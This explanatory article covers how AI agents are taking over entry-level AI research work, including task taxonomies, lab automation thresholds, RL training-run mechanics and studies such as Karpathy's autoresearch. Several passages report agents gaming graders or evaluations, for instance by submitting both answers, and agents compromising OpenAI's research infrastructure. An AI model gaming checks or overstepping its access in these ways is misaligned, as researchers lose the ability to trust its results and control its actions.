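# The automation of entry-level AI research and the researcher's move to directing AI systems

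## What AI researchers do and which of it is entry-level

Automating entry-level AI research means handing routine research work from people to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as by writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. At laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, agents now write much of the code for experiments. They also launch and monitor training runs. A training run is one execution of the process that adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. People still direct the work by choosing the question, specifying the task, allocating computing power, judging the result and taking responsibility for it.

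The handover has been quick. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how it happened at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, like the staff of any technology company. For the next two years, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the answers into a text editor. Coding agents that could edit whole files came in 2025, and agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. These figures count agents' running time, which gives only a rough idea of scale because an agent can run for an hour and produce nothing useful.

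### How laboratories make a model

A language model begins as a network of random parameters. In pre-training, a laboratory runs a large body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next word. After weeks or months of this on thousands of chips, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, the laboratory makes it a better one by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

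The large training run that produces a released model is a small part of researchers' daily work. Much of their work is running smaller experiments beforehand to test whether a change should be included in that run. According to OpenAI, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations (tests of what a model can do), build the software to try the improvement at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then integrate what works into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

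Job titles only loosely match the work people do. Research scientists mostly propose ideas and interpret results. Research engineers mostly turn ideas into working code and make it fast, while infrastructure staff keep the clusters of chips running. Interns are usually students who come for a few months, and residents join on fixed-term programmes, often from another field. Both typically get a project that a senior colleague has outlined. In its statistics, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so a figure for its median researcher may describe someone who never designs an experiment.

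### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Official job descriptions are also a poor guide to what agents could take over. The US government's Occupational Information Network (O\*NET) describes about 1,000 jobs. Its nearest entry to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed there is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found this far too vague to track anything with. Their own list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

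Suppose a team suspects that near-duplicate documents in the training data are making a model worse at mathematics. In the decide phase, someone judges whether testing this is worth two weeks and a share of the chips. In the design phase, the team plans which models to train, how large to make them, and what to compare them with. In the build phase, they write the filter and assemble the cleaned dataset. In the run phase, they train the models and keep the machines working. They then analyse the scores to work out whether the difference is real or an accident of the random starting point, and communicate the answer in a memo or a meeting.

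Epoch AI divides each phase further. Under "run", it separates monitoring runs (watching for problems and fixing them) from keeping the hardware going and from keeping the service to customers stable. It split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also considered arranging the list by pre-training, post-training and use, but decided against it because writing experiment code would have appeared under every heading and because real training is messier than the two-stage account suggests.

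They then gave every task a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | Label | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is an occasional convenience, for looking something up or polishing a text; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
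| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

A researcher becomes a director somewhere between level 3, where they still coordinate the task and delegate parts of it, and level 4, where they delegate the whole task and wait for a result to approve.

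Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and raters could easily disagree about where the line between those two levels falls. Anthropic has since applied the same scale to its own work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model, Claude, investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the ratings. In August Claude led about 26% of the measured work and did none of it autonomously. Anthropic was rating its own work with its own product, and another rater might well have given a higher or lower figure.

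OpenAI instead used the list to sort what its agents write. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, technical help and the monitoring of runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a very small share. The measure probably understates planning, because a decision takes few words to write down. Still, the result fits what researchers had expected before agents were very useful to them.

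Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of their work AI might take over. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on implementation, meaning coding and debugging, and thought that forming hypotheses and analysing results would take longer to automate. Owen rated writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs among the easiest tasks to automate, and choosing research directions and interpreting results among the hardest. Detailed experiment planning, performance engineering and organising training across many machines fell in between. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic experiment planning is.

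The participants disagreed much more about pace. Two expected agents to run experiments from a plain-language description within five years, which could cover half or more of their work, going by how they said they spent their time. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Eight people are a small sample, but their ordering of the tasks has held up well so far. The two optimists look closest on pace, because what they predicted for 2029 is much like what OpenAI described in 2026.

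### What makes a task entry-level

The tasks at Owen's easy end resemble the ones that laboratories give to newcomers, for much the same reasons: someone else specifies the task, it takes hours or days, and someone else can check the result without redoing the work. Work with these three features is entry-level in the sense that matters for automation, even if it demands a lot of technical skill, because the label describes how work is delegated.

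A senior engineer might ask a newcomer to find out why a training program crashes whenever it runs on more than a certain number of chips. The crash defines the problem, the search takes an afternoon or two, and running the program again shows whether the fix worked. Owen points out that easy verification lowers the need for reliability. In this case, a wrong fix means little more than another attempt.

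Testing a change to a model's architecture also fits the description of entry-level work, though less closely. A colleague describes the change and asks for a comparison with the existing design on a small model, which produces a number within a few days. But the code can run without errors and still compare the two designs unfairly, for instance if the new one has trained on slightly more data. A reviewer can't detect this from the number alone and has to read the set-up as well.

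Deciding whether to scale up a new post-training recipe, or use it on a much larger model, is Epoch AI's example of a task that takes "taste". Taste is the skill of telling in advance which questions and experiments will prove worthwhile. The decision may take a single meeting, so length is no obstacle, but nobody can write a specification that settles it without already having that taste. The laboratory can check the decision only after it has used the computing power, and even then it can't see how the other choice would have turned out.

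Interpreting a strange result comes closer to being entry-level work, but the answer is hard to check. Suppose a model has become better at programming and worse at following instructions, and a manager asks why. The manager can assign that question in one sentence, and answering it may take two days. But a plausible wrong explanation looks very much like a right one, and the manager may need further experiments to tell them apart, which is more of the same work. Of the three features, checkability seems to matter most in separating entry-level tasks from the rest.

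### Two laboratory thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to define when AI can do a newcomer's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a target in an October 2025 livestream. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he thought it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the intern goal reached. It defined such an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some "that would take a skilled researcher a few days". The system planned for 2028 could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

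Altman's phrase compared the system with a person, but OpenAI's later definition describes tasks instead, which makes the goal easier to reach. OpenAI, which also measured whether the goal was met, set no minimum success rate, no limit on how often a researcher may step in, and no minimum share of an intern's duties. A system that finished one three-day task in five, with a researcher correcting it along the way, would arguably qualify.

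Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, certain capabilities triggered stricter safeguards. One such capability in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was AI R&D-4. A model would have it if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level, "remote-only" researcher at the company. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protection against theft, identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, and explain how it had reduced those risks.

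The word "fully" makes this standard much stricter than OpenAI's, because an entry-level researcher has to handle whatever comes up, including vague requests, meetings and projects that change direction partway through. "Remote-only" excludes duties that require someone to be in the building. Anthropic set no trial period or cost limit. It said the threshold could be ruled out by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own, but this shortcut works only while models fail at such tasks. The standard also shifts over time, because an entry-level researcher who spends the day working with agents has a different job from one hired in 2024.

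In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the company rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, no longer mentions the entry-level researcher in its threshold for automated research. Anthropic will now consider the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably stems from automated research.

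Anthropic defines that acceleration as double the fastest sustained rate of progress it has seen without significant help from AI, so that two ordinary years of progress fit into one. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, which may not double progress. Steady progress wouldn't count either, even if it would have slowed without AI.

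How close Anthropic is to these thresholds is disputed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes the company's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration condition, and concludes that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

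### Task, job and process

OpenAI's definition concerns tasks, while Anthropic's 2025 wording concerned a job and its 2026 wording concerns a whole research process. People often conflate the three when they argue about automation.

Owen reports that economists generally see automation as happening to individual tasks, so some parts of an occupation can change completely while others stay the same. A technology may replace people at a task, make them faster at it, or lower the skill it requires. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* reviewed 19 major studies and found that most assess AI's effect on tasks, skills or job vacancies and then combine the results by occupation.

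The share of a newcomer's duties that an agent can perform can be a misleading guide to whether a laboratory still needs the newcomer. If an agent can perform nine of ten duties, the tenth may take only an hour a week, and the laboratory hardly needs the newcomer. But specifying and checking the agent's work on the other nine may fill the week, which makes the newcomer a junior director. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. This is a strong claim about tasks, but it leaves open whether OpenAI could do without interns, whom it also assesses as potential colleagues.

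The research process also includes choosing questions, obtaining chips and waiting for results, so a laboratory could automate every entry-level task and still be slowed by one of these. An automated process might also drop some tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of the summary memo, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways of communicating with each other. The most extreme form of automation is what AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

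People who agree on all of this still expect different results from the handover. Some think researchers will direct many agents and get far more done. Others expect a smaller gain, because limited computing power, slow experiments and human review will hold back output however fast agents write code. A more radical view is that directing is also a set of tasks, and that AI will take those over too. Some also worry about how future directors will learn to direct. If judgement comes from years of debugging and failed runs, a laboratory that gives all such work to agents may end up with nobody able to check them.

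## How a reinforcement-learning training run is handed to an AI

A single RL run includes much of the work that laboratories used to give to newcomers, so it shows fairly precisely which tasks are being handed to AI. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* gives an unusually complete example. Its researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to teach a small vision model to count coloured stars in a picture. Codex did the work on one graphics processor (GPU), and the researchers wrote no code. A laboratory's runs are far larger but go through much the same stages.

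### From the question to the test run

A person still asks the question, in this case whether training could make a two-billion-parameter model count reliably. A junior researcher would once have turned such a question into a plan. NVIDIA's researchers instead typed a few lines giving the goal, the training method, the task, a baseline measurement and a five-hour limit, and Codex turned these into a series of experiments.

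The run then needs a grader and a set of tasks for the model to attempt, called an environment. Writing them is a natural job for a newcomer. Codex modelled its work on an existing environment and wrote a program that draws coloured stars on canvases of different sizes. The researchers asked to see several examples. This step is easy to skip, but the model will learn whatever the grader rewards, so someone has to decide whether that is what they wanted.

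The model is tested before training to get a baseline. Codex set aside 64 pictures for this, and the model counted every colour correctly in 16 of them, or 25%. A baseline is easy to measure but also easy to get wrong. If the baseline test cuts off long answers and later tests don't, the results will overstate how much the model improved. Someone also has to choose which score to use. NVIDIA's grader gave partial credit, and by that measure the untrained model already averaged 0.71 out of 1.

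The configuration is a file of settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the number of attempts at each task and the maximum answer length. Newcomers tend to start from a colleague's file and change a few values. Agents do much the same, starting from the recipes stored beside the training code, while a person sets the budget of time and chips.

A short test run, or smoke test, shows whether all the pieces work together. Codex ran its first smoke test before the research began. It installed the software, downloaded the model, moved large files to the right disk and fixed faults until one training step finished, which took 40 minutes to an hour. Researchers used to take faults like these to more experienced colleagues. According to OpenAI, several of its teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined in 2026, and one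 team has stopped holding them.

### The arithmetic of a training step

After the launch, the run repeats the same step many times. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of RL, the model attempts one task several times, and the training program compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

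Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = √0.1875 = 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the word choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, roughly in proportion to the advantages.

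| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success therefore changes the model a lot, while a routine one barely changes it. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the computing power used.

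The difficulty of the tasks therefore matters a lot. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 0.99⁸ = 92% of groups. If it solves the task half the time, fewer than 1% of groups carry no signal. Someone has to find tasks that the model solves sometimes, and replace them as it improves. An agent can do this routine work by running the model on candidate tasks and dropping those it always or never solves. But dropping the hard ones also changes what the model will become good at, so a person has reason to review what the agent dropped. Partial credit also helps, because rewards can then differ within a group even when no attempt is fully right.

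### Watching the run and finding faults

A long training run can go wrong at any hour, so junior researchers used to watch its charts. They got most of the information they needed from five quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Bad reading | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average score on the training tasks | Flat, or a sudden jump | Flat: tasks too hard or too easy, or a broken grader. Jump: the model may have found a flaw in the grader |
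| Held-out score | Score on tasks kept out of training | Flat or falling while reward rises | The model is memorising the training tasks or exploiting the grader |
| Entropy | How varied the model's next-word choices are | A fast fall, or a sharp rise | Fall: the model has settled on a few answers and stopped exploring. Rise: its output is becoming random |
| Drift | Distance from the starting model | A steep climb | Updates are too large, and the model may be losing other abilities |
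| Response length | Words or word-pieces per attempt | Growth without better scores, or a collapse | Growth: padding, or answers running into the length limit. Collapse: the model has stopped working through the problem |

Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next words. It is 0 when one word has all the probability and 1.39 when four words are equally likely. Researchers usually measure drift from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_new / p_start) over text that the new model generates.

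Most of these readings can also have a harmless explanation. NVIDIA's researchers had Codex implement a new RL method from a recent paper and use it to train a model on mathematics. The model reached higher accuracy in fewer steps than with a variant of GRPO, but its answers were much longer. The extra length could be padding or the reasoning that produced the better answers, and the length chart alone doesn't show which.

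A rising reward can also mean that the model is exploiting a flaw in the grader. If the star-counting grader only checked whether the right number appeared somewhere in the answer, a model could get full marks by listing every number from 0 to 20. As it learned to do this, its reward would rise, and so would its held-out score if the same grader marked both. The growing response length might make someone suspicious, and reading ten answers would show what the model was doing.

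In the Stanford study *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed changes to training code. The score depended on how well the resulting model predicted the next piece of text. Several times during early development, a change let that model see the text it was supposed to predict. The researchers then froze the evaluation settings and wrote a test in which the model predicts one piece at a time.

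Agents now do much of this watching. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how the research team used Codex to monitor and debug that model's own training run. Agents seem well suited to such checks, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeed at 79% of them. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, describes a similar routine in its reinforcement-learning team. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads logs, analyses the measurements and repairs code, and people join in for critical decisions. MiniMax says the agent handles 30–50% of the workflow but doesn't explain how it measured this.

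Diagnosing a training run is harder than monitoring it, because a flat reward can have several causes, each with a different fix. In an earlier session of NVIDIA's project, GRPO had not improved star counting at all. Codex proposed supervised fine-tuning (training the model directly on correct answers) instead, as a good junior researcher might have, and it worked.

The same agent also made mistakes that few junior researchers would. In long sessions it could forget the objective or the stopping rule, and a follow-up question from a researcher sometimes led it to end the session early. At other times it got stuck doing runs that were too short, or used too few examples, to show anything. To deal with this, NVIDIA's researchers set firm budgets and had the agent keep a diary. They advise treating Codex as a "capable intern or junior colleague", whose work a researcher must be able to validate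 without knowing every line.

### Stopping, comparing and writing up

An agent can follow a stopping rule written in advance, such as ending the run if the held-out score has not risen for 200 steps. Extending a promising run is more of a management question, since it takes chips from another project. Some reasons to stop don't appear in the run's metrics. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service that training depended on and paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

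The comparison with the baseline uses the same 64 pictures as before. NVIDIA's first fine-tuning run raised accuracy from 25% to 78%. With more data and more steps, accuracy reached 95.3% and then 96.9%, all in under an hour. Codex also wrote the report, which noted that the remaining errors were counts that were off by one and suggested training on more crowded pictures next. A junior researcher used to write this kind of report, and a senior colleague would still want to check whether the numbers support it.

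### Karpathy's autoresearch

NVIDIA's workflow is an RL version of the arrangement in *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published in March 2026. *Autoresearch* covers pre-training, using a very small language model on one GPU. The person edits a plain-text file of instructions, and the agent edits a single file that holds the model's design, its settings and the training procedure. A third file, which neither of them changes, prepares the data and measures the result.

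Each run lasts five minutes and produces one number, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the number improves, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it undoes it and tries something else. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed time makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each example, but it also gets through fewer of them in five minutes, and the final number reflects both.

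Karpathy used to run this loop by hand. In his *nanochat* (2025), the source of autoresearch's training code, he describes making a change, retraining a 12-layer model for about five minutes and checking the charts to see if it helped. With autoresearch, he writes the instructions and an AI agent does the rest.

He then let an agent run for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. Applied together to a larger model, they cut training time by 11%. According to the project's *Leaderboard*, the agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and on a 24-layer one its changes reduced the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Only about 3% of the experiments led to an improvement, but a low success rate matters little when a program runs them.

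Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, older methods that search automatically for good settings and model designs. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. He is right about what the agent could do, but that doesn't show how much of the 11% depended on those abilities.

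The scale is also very modest, as the agent had only about 630 lines of code to work on. Karpathy conceded that "it's a lot more complex at scale of course", but he expects every leading laboratory to do the same.

The largest improvement on the leaderboard came a few days before the agent's result, when Karpathy switched to a different set of training texts at a contributor's suggestion. The time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a saving of about 44 minutes, compared with 13 for the agent's 20 changes combined. In the public version of autoresearch, the training texts are set in the file that the agent may not edit. For now, a person decides what the agent may change, and this limits the improvements it can find.

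### The Stanford study

Si and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could come up with research ideas of any kind, have a machine test them, and learn from the results. One part of their system turns an idea written in plain English into code, another finds free GPUs, and a third runs the experiment and returns a score.

They tried it on two problems. The post-training problem was to improve on GRPO as a way of teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time. The pre-training problem was to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible.

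The search began with a batch of 50 or 80 ideas. In each later round, the model wrote some new ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and others that had to differ from what it had already tried. The share of combined ideas gradually increased. Within ten rounds, the best results were well above the baselines.

| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to target |
|---|---|---|
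| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human results for post-training come from students on a Stanford course who had the same problem as an assignment. Those for pre-training come from contributors to a public speed contest who had been improving on each other's code since 2024. The models matched good students but fell far short of the contest specialists. The models tested were from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

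The study is also relevant to the AutoML objection. The winning post-training recipe came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that a simplified version of GRPO worked better here and then tuned its settings precisely. About 41% of Sonnet's ideas only changed settings. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed new algorithms 96% of the time, but its best accuracy was lower, at 61.6%. In pre-training, Opus won by combining several changes to the model's design with some tuning. So the agents went beyond tuning, but tuning still accounted for one of the two best results.

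In a second experiment, the researchers used RL to train a model to generate better ideas. Each idea's reward was its score, or zero if its code failed to run. Over 40 rounds on the post-training problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round did not improve.

The GRPO arithmetic helps to explain why. When many ideas in a group fail and score zero, the mean is low. An idea that runs and only matches the 48% baseline is then far above a mean of 0.253, so training reinforces it. An ambitious idea with a bug in its code gets a negative advantage, however good it might have been. The model therefore learned to favor safe ideas. In the pre-training version, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were variants of two simple tricks, and by the end 119 were. The model's reasoning also became much shorter, probably because ideas that needed longer reasoning were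 less likely to run.

### Luck, and the step to larger models

Two runs with identical settings rarely give the same result, because the order of the data may differ and, in RL, the model's attempts are random. Karpathy trained one version of nanochat seven times with the same command, and its scores on a set of language tests ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565. If an agent had made a different useless change before each run, one of those changes would have looked like a clear improvement.

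The problem grows with the number of attempts. If an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and the noise follows a bell curve, the best will look, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The standard deviation of Karpathy's seven scores is about 0.005, so the apparent gain would be around 0.013. The real improvements his agent found raised the average score by 0.012, from 0.257 to 0.269.

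Karpathy's result is credible because he retrained the improved model five times and averaged the scores. An average that far above the old one is very unlikely to be luck. Autoresearch also selects changes by how well the model predicts text, which is a much steadier measure than the language tests. But the agent keeps only changes that beat the record, so one lucky run can cause it to discard later changes that are real improvements.

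This makes other results in this section look weaker. The last step in Codex's report, from 95.3% to 96.9%, is the difference between 61 and 62 correct pictures out of 64. It is no evidence that the extra data helped, although the rise from 16 to 62 plainly is. The 0.6-point lead over the best Stanford student is also doubtful, because the search chose from hundreds of ideas and scored each one at its best point during training. Repeating the runs would help, but five repeats take five times the computing power, and someone has to decide which results are worth repeating.

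Even a real improvement may not carry over to a larger model. In Karpathy's records, the original batch size, or amount of text the model processes before each update, was about half a million word-pieces. That suited the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with twice as much. An agent working only on the small model would have had no reason to change the setting. Short runs similarly favour changes that speed up early learning, including some that would hold the model back later.

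The agent's 20 changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, which is encouraging, but both models are tiny. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas worked on larger models or other data, and they list this first among the study's limitations. Karpathy proposes having groups of agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. Each promotion costs more than the last, so fewer ideas can be tested at each larger size. The largest runs are too expensive to repeat, so whoever approves one has to rely on results from smaller models.

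## The view that researchers become directors and get more done

People still approve the largest runs, choose what to study and decide what a grader should reward. Many at the laboratories expect the whole research staff to spend most of its time on decisions like these, and to get far more done, because agents will carry out the rest of the work cheaply.

### The argument for it

OpenAI's leadership already describes its research organisation this way. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its research priorities still come from people, who also choose which ideas and findings deserve more work and when a system should be scaled up, paused or released. Two days later Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, made the business case in *The Work Now Within Reach*, writing that agents give researchers "more capacity to pursue promising ideas" (Friar, 2026). Her heading "More work becomes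 worth doing" summarises the economic claim that as execution gets easier, people will attempt projects that used to require too much time or expertise.

Anthropic expects something similar. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company has set out three scenarios and thinks the most likely is that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of research and model development.

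Both companies sell these agents, so their optimism is not surprising. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic make a more detailed argument and test part of it. They write that alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, has more promising directions than people to pursue them. Every hour spent on a well-specified problem is therefore taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". They argue that if agents can handle the well-specified problems, people can take more of those bets.

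The researchers chose a test problem with a clear score. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers that a method closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

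A little human direction helped the agents. When the researchers started each agent on a different, loosely worded idea, the group improved faster and finished higher than when the agents chose their own starting points. Agents that chose for themselves soon converged on a few approaches. More detailed instructions seemed to hurt. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents with no set procedure, which ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

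It is less clear that the handover freed people for riskier research. The researchers tried hard to create test data that the agents could not exploit, but the agents still found tricks that no researcher had predicted. One was to submit both possible answers to a question and see which raised the score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing evaluations, which is a director's task but not an especially adventurous one. They also tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, though they suspect that a better set-up might have done more.

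### A director's working day

On the team that suspected near-duplicate documents of making its model worse at mathematics, a director might start the morning by reviewing what the agents did overnight. One has written the filter, another has trained two small models, and a third stopped at midnight because a disk was full. The director reads the filter's output, notices that it has removed legitimate variants of the same exercise, and returns the filter to the agent with a clearer definition of a duplicate. By the afternoon there is a score, and someone has to interpret it and decide whether it justifies a larger run.

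Writing the specification takes more of the day than an outsider might expect. In *How Anthropic Builds AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Ojstersek, 2026), Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering, says that engineers should define the outcome they want instead of simply assigning a task. "Build me a dashboard" is a poor request because it doesn't explain what the dashboard should accomplish or what success looks like. Lesse's team built a feature in which a second agent compares the result with the outcome the engineer described and sends it back if it falls short, before a person sees it.

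*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* gives the most detailed account of how staff divide the work. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 sessions with its coding agent from that February and August. The findings are early, from when Claude Opus 4 was among the best models available. They may also be too favourable, because the staff were answering their employer, without anonymity, about its own product.

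They handed over work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull, and kept high-level design and anything that needed taste. Many called that boundary a "moving target", and design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of agent sessions in six months. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. One obstacle was what an engineer called the "cold start problem". The agent lacks much of what people know about their team's code, and explaining it can take longer than doing the job.

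Some already thought of themselves as managers of agents. One estimated that more than 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code, and another expected to be responsible for "the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". A researcher who ran many copies of a model at once, each trying a different approach, compared a better model to a faster car and many copies to "a million horses", because the copies could test a lot of ideas.

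OpenAI reports that by 2026 a growing number of its researchers were running four or more agents at the same time. It counts each person's daily peak and includes agents that other agents started, so a researcher who launched only one could qualify. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Fortune concludes that a few people are comfortable with many agents, while most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly".

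The agents also need redirecting. Over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the first half of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. Academic scientists seem to work similarly, though with shorter requests. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. They found that the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

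Their results also complicate the idea that people choose the research and AI carries it out. Scientists who were developing a specific research question usually supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. But when they were still exploring directions, they often asked it what to investigate.

Choosing what to scale gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Lesse says a team of eight engineers that used to work on one or two projects at a time can now run four or five. Almost every engineer may have to act as technical lead, and the bottleneck has moved from building things to deciding what to build, so the team needs more product managers. Lesse's engineers make software products, where a wrong choice wastes some work. In a laboratory, it can also take up chips that another experiment needed.

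### Two economic models of directing

Economists had reasons to expect gains from this arrangement long before language models. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano models a firm whose workers face both common and rare problems. Workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert, who spends a fixed time on each. The firm therefore uses its scarcest knowledge only on problems the workers can't solve.

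An expert who needs half an hour for each exception can deal with 16 in an eight-hour day. If the workers solve a share p of problems on their own, the team can take on 16 / (1 − p) problems a day. That is 32 problems when p is 50%, 64 when it is 75% and 160 when it is 90%. If the workers are AI agents, this is the most hopeful version of the director's job, since every better model would let the same researcher handle far more problems.

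This view assumes that workers know when they are stuck. A junior colleague who can't fix a crash usually says so, but an agent may return a wrong answer that looks like a right one. The expert then has to check every task. If each check takes half an hour, the expert can get through only 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, whether agents can handle 50% or 90% of them without help. The view also assumes that the expert knows more than the agents about the tasks they can't handle, which may not remain true.

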